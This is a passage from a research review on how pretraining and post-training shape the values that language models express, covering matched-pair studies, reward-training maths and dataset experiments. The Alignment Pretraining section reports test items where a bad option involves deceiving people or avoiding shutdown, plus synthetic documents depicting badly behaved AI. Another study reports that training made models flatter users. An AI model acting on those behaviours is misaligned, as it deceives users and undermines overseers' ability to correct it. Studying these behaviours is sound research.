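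Another way is to show the base model several completed items on unrelated topics before the first portrait. This can teach the format without changing the model, provided the examples use all the options equally often.

Dierking and colleagues also had models answer in their own words, without answer options, and used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to rate each answer on a seven-point scale. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) applies a free-text method to a true matched pair, Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version. Both versions respond to the same conflicts between values, and GPT-4o scores the responses. The paper presents the comparison as preliminary because it covers only one model family.

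Even with free text, the two versions are not fully comparable. A base model may wander off topic or continue with another question, and a judge may find values more easily in an assistant's clear prose.

A third approach is to compare two versions of a model that can both answer value questionnaires. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how models cooperate, uses three versions from each of seven model lines: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, and the version after preference optimization or reinforcement learning. Researchers could give value questionnaires to the second and third versions in a set like this. A change between them would be hard to attribute to learning the answer format. But the comparison would miss any values the model picked up during supervised fine-tuning, where Lee and colleagues found nearly all of the change.

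Liu and colleagues teach the base models to answer by first fine-tuning them on an equal mix of two groups' opinions. Most of the models then start without a strong lean to either side. This is a good starting point for studying later training, but it replaces the base model's own leanings, which a matched-pair study is meant to measure.

### Other differences hidden in a pair

Even a perfect survey of a base model wouldn't show what a model learns from human writing alone, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained on other models' output. It uses OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner case, comparing it to steel made before the first atomic tests, free of radioactive contamination.

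If a base model has already learned to write like an assistant, its value profile will be closer to the finished model's, and post-training will shift it less. This could partly explain the stable rankings that Song and colleagues found. The profile would then come from pretraining in one sense, but the pretraining text would include output from other companies' post-trained models.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training is also blurred. Many developers end pretraining with a phase, often called mid-training, on selected text that can include questions with answers. They may release the resulting model as the base model and say little about what the phase contained. Any effect of mid-training on values would then be counted as an effect of pretraining. Companies also seldom disclose their post-training data in full, so a shift in the value profile shows that post-training changed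 it, but not which part of post-training did.

*Whose Norms?* (2026) examines how models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences. It found that post-training moved Llama and Qwen models further toward accommodating personal preferences than it moved other families. The developers' published descriptions suggest a reason. Mistral, for instance, describes its model as instruction-tuned but without moderation mechanisms. The paper treats these descriptions as context, not as proof of cause.

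Because model families differ, a few pairs are also weak evidence for general claims. With n pairs, the smallest p-value a one-sided sign-flip test can give is 1/2ⁿ, when all the pairs change in the same direction. Song and colleagues had four pairs, so their smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, which doesn't reach the usual 5% level. Running each model 27 times, as Han and colleagues did, makes each model's average more precise but adds no new pairs.

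Researchers could use far more pairs of models from before and after post-training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists at least 50, including 11 from the Falcon family and 11 from Gemma. These pairs aren't fully independent, because models in a family often share data and methods, so a good analysis would treat the family as the unit. Chetvergov and colleagues, who found no significant effect of post-training, had pairs from 13 families.

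### New values or a character already learned

Even if the shift reflects a real change in values and not just the model getting better at answering questions, researchers disagree about what that change consists of. Some think post-training instills values the model did not have. Others think pretraining teaches the model to imitate many different people, from the kind to the ruthless, and post-training selects one of these characters as the default.

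The mathematics of reward training seems to favor selection. Dierking and colleagues use a standard result for training that maximizes a reward r but penalizes departures from the starting model. The best possible outcome gives each answer y the probability

P_after(y) ∝ P_before(y) · exp(β·r(y))

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Training of this kind only reweights answers the model could already give, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero. For two answers A and B, taking logarithms gives

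ln[P_after(A)/P_after(B)] = ln[P_before(A)/P_before(B)] + β·[r(A) − r(B)]

Measured in natural log-odds, the finished model's preference is the starting model's preference plus a shift from training. If the starting model gives a kind answer a probability of 20% and a domineering one 80%, a shift of 3 toward the kind answer raises its probability to 83%.

This doesn't settle the argument, because a language model gives almost every sentence some probability, so in that sense reward training could select nearly anything. Dierking and colleagues could train models toward either side of six cultural-value conflicts, even when the starting model leaned the other way. The reversal can be read as evidence that training instills values, or as selection, since both sides are common in human writing. One of the starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, was already an assistant, so the result doesn't only concern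 base models.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) offers evidence that pretraining can affect a model's character in ways that appear only after fine-tuning. It compares two models that differed only in their pretraining. One was trained on text about a desired character from the start, and the other had ordinary pretraining. On a test of the intended values, the two base models scored 52.1% and 49.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. After fine-tuning meant to bring out the character, they scored 66.7% and 55.2%, so the gap grew from 2.8 points to 11.5.

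This is a problem for the matched-pair design, because a researcher who surveyed only the first model's two versions would credit the whole rise to post-training, when part of it depended on the pretraining text. The effects of the two stages are not additive, so a base model's profile can understate what pretraining contributed. The base models may also have already differed in a way the test was too insensitive to detect. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* concludes that pretraining can instill values in a character, but that post-training is still needed to turn them into behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise varies the pretraining text about AI and gives the resulting base models the TRAIT test, which would make little sense if every base model were a neutral starting point.

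On both views, post-training helps cause the finished profile, since without it the model would not answer this way by default. The views differ on where the profile's content came from. One could test this by giving a base model a short description of a helpful assistant and asking it to complete the questionnaire as that assistant. If its profile matched the finished model's, the model had already learned the character in pretraining, and post-training mainly made it permanent. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the description might have been too short to elicit the right character.

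## Training experiments that vary the data on purpose

Researchers can test how training data affects a model's values by training several copies of one base model the same way on different data and comparing the results. All the copies had the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain a difference between them. They also all learn to answer questions, which removes the main difficulty in comparing a base model with its finished version.

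Let A and B be two datasets. Each trained copy's profile is the base model's profile plus a shift, so

profile(A) − profile(B) = (base + shift(A)) − (base + shift(B)) = shift(A) − shift(B)

When two models are trained from the same base model on different datasets, subtracting one value profile from the other cancels the base profile, so researchers don't have to survey the base model. The subtraction also removes the effects of whatever the datasets have in common. If both teach politeness, the comparison will show no effect of politeness training. If the datasets differ in several ways, researchers can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

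### Two ordinary datasets, two sets of stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on each of two popular supervised fine-tuning datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks with answers. People mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them particular values.

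The researchers then asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They adapted the questions from prompts by people in 75 countries. Each model wrote five answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. In a check of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

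On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models had learned the most common stances in their data. Of the examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

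This is strong evidence that the choice of dataset changed the models' stances, but less clear evidence that it changed their values. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, so the model trained on them may have learned to be evasive. Alpaca's supportive lean extended across topics, so the model trained on it may have learned to agree in general. Like elevation on a questionnaire, a habit of agreeing raises support for every cause without changing which causes the model prefers. Subtracting each model's average support over all 11 topics would help separate this habit from a change in values.

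### When preference training changes little

Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference optimization to the fine-tuned models, using two standard datasets and three methods. PPO trains a separate reward model and uses it for reinforcement learning, while DPO and SimPO learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers report "minimal to no value drift".

Some of their figures are larger than that description suggests. On one dataset, support on climate change rose by 0.27 with SimPO and 0.20 with PPO, which is more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration. With DPO, no stance on the three tabulated topics changed by more than 0.13.

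They attribute the small changes to the standard datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. Training on such pairs has little effect on a value that both answers express.

To test this, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a position and one against it. DPO now raised the smallest Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved only partway toward them, because it had seldom taken that side after fine-tuning. SimPO, which stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by a set margin, raised support by 0.15.

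PPO changed nothing, even with these strongly contrasting answers. It penalizes departures from the fine-tuned model, and the stances moved more when the researchers weakened the penalty. So even if a company's preference data clearly favor kindness, we can't tell how much kinder the finished model became without knowing how the company used the data.

### Models that exaggerate the mixture

Liu and colleagues changed less between training runs. They took American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They trained on half the questions, each in 25 rewordings, and tested on the other half.

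They then trained three base models on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Only the answers changed from one mixture to the next. They combined supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question) in five training paths.

If a model's answer matches the first group on n₁ questions and the second group on n₂, its agreement score is

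Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means the model agrees equally with both. If p is the first group's share of the training answers, the amplification score is

Amp = Agr − p when p > 0.5, and p − Agr when p < 0.5

For example, if 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model sides with Democrats on 90% of questions, it has amplified the imbalance by 20 points. The table shows the published scores averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups.

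| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15.4 points | −5.0 points |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

A model that always gave the more common answer would average +25 points across these mixtures, so amplification after fine-tuning was more than half the maximum. On new questions, the models still leaned the same way as their data, but usually less strongly.

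The scoring accounts for part of the amplification. A model that has learned a 60/40 split perfectly would give the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Liu and colleagues count only the most probable answer, so the model would appear to give the majority's answer every time. When they compared full probability distributions instead, amplification was smaller, especially after fine-tuning alone, but it didn't disappear.

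Amplification could help explain why some models seem to exaggerate the human ranking of values. If the people who write example replies choose the kinder option 70% of the time, a model trained on those replies may choose it 85% of the time. The model could therefore end up kinder than people are without its developers intending it. But the results for new questions suggest that this exaggeration would be strongest on subjects the training data cover directly.

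Amplification largely vanished when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and their agreement scores stayed close to the mixture. The training also differed, because GPT-5.4 had written reasoning to justify each answer in the fine-tuning and DPO examples. Researchers may therefore find gaps of different sizes between a model's values depending on whether they survey it with or without reasoning.

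### Preferences that resist correction

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily further training can remove a preference. They fine-tuned 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B on different data mixtures, so that the versions' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each version further on every mixture.

A second round of fine-tuning brought all 11 versions back to equal agreement, whatever their starting preference. For each version, some mixture with 40% to 60% Democratic answers was enough. DPO on a balanced mixture left the versions close to their starting preferences. To correct a strong preference, DPO needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers.

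GRPO sometimes failed with every mixture. In GRPO, the model writes eight answers to a question, and training uses each answer's *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If a model already gives the same answer all eight times, the rewards are nearly equal and there is little to learn from. The model never tries the answer that would have earned a higher reward.

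The most resistant path was fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO. On this path, 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions never reached equal agreement. Every stage before the last used the starting mixture, so these models had two rounds of one-sided training before the correction began. The extra round, rather than the combination of methods, may explain some of their resistance.

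A model's training history can also affect how easily its answers change, even when a single questionnaire given under ordinary conditions wouldn't show the difference. The researchers told models to ignore the question and pick the opposing group's answer. Among models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, compared with 14% for those that had leaned Democratic from the start.

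Models can pick up preferences even from data that have nothing to do with opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer mathematics, knowledge and common-sense questions, then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models came to lean the same way as the model that had written their training data. Companies often train models on other models' output, so checking a dataset for statements about values may not be enough to show what values a model will learn from it.

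### Fine-tuning on Schwartz's values

Political stances are only loosely related to Schwartz's ten values, which Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained on directly in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They wrote 594 statements expressing these values and recorded how three open models (Llama, Qwen and Falcon, with 7 or 8 billion parameters) rated each one from 1 to 6. They then fine-tuned each model on its own ratings, except that they changed every rating for one value to 1. They also trained a control version of each model on its unchanged ratings.

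On new statements, the average rating for the chosen value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points, depending on the model. Ratings for the other values changed by only 0.18 to 0.56 points on average. So about 16,000 short training examples, none of which showed how to treat a user, were enough to lower a value's rating by nearly half the scale.

To see whether behavior changed as well, the researchers had the models judge posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o had marked each post with the value at stake and the verdict expected from someone who cares little about that value. The score for a change in verdicts was

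gain = Σ w · (P_after − P_control)

summed over the three possible verdicts, with w = 1 for the expected verdict, −1 for the opposite one and 0.5 for a neutral one. The average gain was 18.5 points for Qwen, 10.6 for Llama and 5.1 for Falcon. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from one verdict to its opposite counts as 20 points, so even Qwen's gain corresponds to a shift of only about 9 percentage points between opposite verdicts.

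The effect also depended on the value. Lowering self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence or universalism changed the verdicts in the expected direction in all three models. Lowering power did so reliably only in Llama, and lowering conformity did so in none. Most conformity statements were about following rules or showing restraint. When the researchers rewrote them to describe actions, the gain became positive in all three models, though it stayed below 4 points. The values a model expresses after training can therefore depend on how those values are worded in the training data.

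Training to raise a value had weaker effects, with average gains of 0.6 to 3.6 points. The models had already rated most values highly, so there was less room to raise them.

In text-based games that reward progress toward goals, models with lower achievement ratings scored fewer points, as expected. But lowering the models' power ratings didn't change the total measure of power in the games for Qwen, reduced it slightly for Falcon and raised it for Llama. Nie and colleagues point out that their statements about power mostly describe legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the games measure harmful forms of power-seeking. Even so, a low power rating on a questionnaire is poor evidence that a model will avoid seeking power.

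### Values trained in before post-training

The experiments above all begin after pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* compares four models of 6.9 billion parameters whose pretraining data differed mainly in its discussion of AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving well in one case and badly in the other.

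Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one that a well-behaved AI would take and one that involved something like deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The researchers had written synthetic documents about the situations in some questions but not others. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
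|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which extended to situations they didn't describe. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action 50% of the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% may mean only that the model became less sensitive to the difference between the actions.

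Unlike many base models, these could handle the answer format, because the last part of their training included multiple-choice questions. The researchers also varied the wording and reversed the order of the options. But they trained each model only once, so they don't know how much the results would differ between training runs.

All four models then had the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, although it had been no better before post-training, possibly because a model that has learned to recognize bad behavior is easier to train out of it. This is another sign that the effects of pretraining and post-training aren't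 simply additive.

Developers can therefore train values into a model before post-training begins, and they don't have to start early. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15.2% bad choices after post-training, compared with 13.2%). If a company released a model trained this way as its base model, a researcher who compared it with the finished model would miss this effect and might attribute the values to human consensus.

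### The missing experiment

These studies show that training data can change the values a model expresses, but not how much of an ordinary ten-value profile comes from training. Bhatia et al. and Liu et al. measured political and social stances in models with at most 8 billion parameters. Their questions were mostly about issues that divide people, whereas most people rank benevolence above power. Nie et al. used Schwartz's values but changed only one value at a time.

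The closest precedent is *From Values to Opinions* (2023), which trained a Llama model toward each of 128 target profiles and compared its answers on the portrait questionnaire with the target. It measured total error, which doesn't distinguish a change in how strongly a model follows the human ranking from a change in the ranking itself. Zhang and colleagues also steered models toward target values, using prompts, or further training where prompts weren't enough.

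A better test would be to train separate copies of one base model toward the human ranking, against it, and in a direction unrelated to it. Researchers could then check whether the statistics in the earlier sections recover the values they had trained in.

The training data could be pairs of replies to people who want advice, with each reply favoring a different value. Let t be the pattern that the researchers want to teach, with ten scores that sum to zero. In pairs that set value v against value w, the reply favoring v would be the preferred one in a share of cases equal to

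0.5 + k(tᵥ − t_w)

where k sets the strength of the training. Averaged over its nine opponents, value v then wins 0.5 + (10/9)k·tᵥ of the time, so the wins follow the intended pattern exactly.

To train toward the human ranking, researchers would set t equal to the human baseline c. With the adult averages from 13 nations and k = 0.14, the benevolent reply would beat the power-seeking one in 83% of comparisons. To train in a direction unrelated to the ranking, they could raise self-direction and lower universalism by equal amounts. People rate these two values the same, so the change is uncorrelated with c. The table adds a control and two versions that test other problems.

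| Version | What the data favor | Expected change relative to the control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Each value wins half the time | None, by definition |
| Toward | The human ranking | Slope b rises, distinctive component stays the same |
| Against | The human ranking reversed | Slope b falls, distinctive component stays the same |
| Across | Self-direction over universalism | Slope stays the same, distinctive component changes for these two values |
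| High ratings | Higher ratings on every questionnaire item | Mean rating rises, centered scores stay the same |
| Questionnaire only | The human ranking, taught only through ratings | Slope rises on the questionnaire, advice changes much less |

The control is necessary because training can have side effects that are the same whichever value is trained. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used preference data to train models toward 15 qualities, from empathy to deception. All 15 kinds of training made the models' language more human-like and made the models more likely to validate and flatter users. Subtracting the control's profile would remove side effects that all the versions share.

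Values also influence one another. Arora and colleagues found that teaching one quality strengthened related qualities and sometimes contrasting ones. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) found that steering a model on one Schwartz value also shifted others. They divide each value's average shift by the size of the target value's shift, so that side effects can be compared between strong and weak training.

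The split into consensus and distinctive components should still work if training has moderate side effects. Suppose training meant to shift values independently of the human ranking raises self-direction by 0.8 and lowers universalism by 0.8, but also raises stimulation by 0.3 and lowers benevolence by 0.4. The slope would fall by about 0.10, and only 4% of the squared shift would lie along the human ranking. If an experiment found half the shift along the ranking, either the training had missed its target or the questionnaire was measuring something else. Human judges could help decide between these explanations by rating advice from each version without knowing which version wrote it.

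Researchers should train models at several values of k and check that the measured change in the profile grows steadily with k. The profile may not change by exactly as much as the data, because Liu and colleagues found that models amplify some imbalances and weaken others. Researchers should also repeat each version with different random seeds and include at least one model much larger than 8 billion parameters.

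Comparing the versions that train toward and against the human ranking would also provide evidence about pretraining. If equally strong datasets moved a model much further toward the ranking than against it, the base model had probably already learned to favor that ranking. Researchers would need to rule out a simpler cause, such as ratings for power that were already too low to fall much further.
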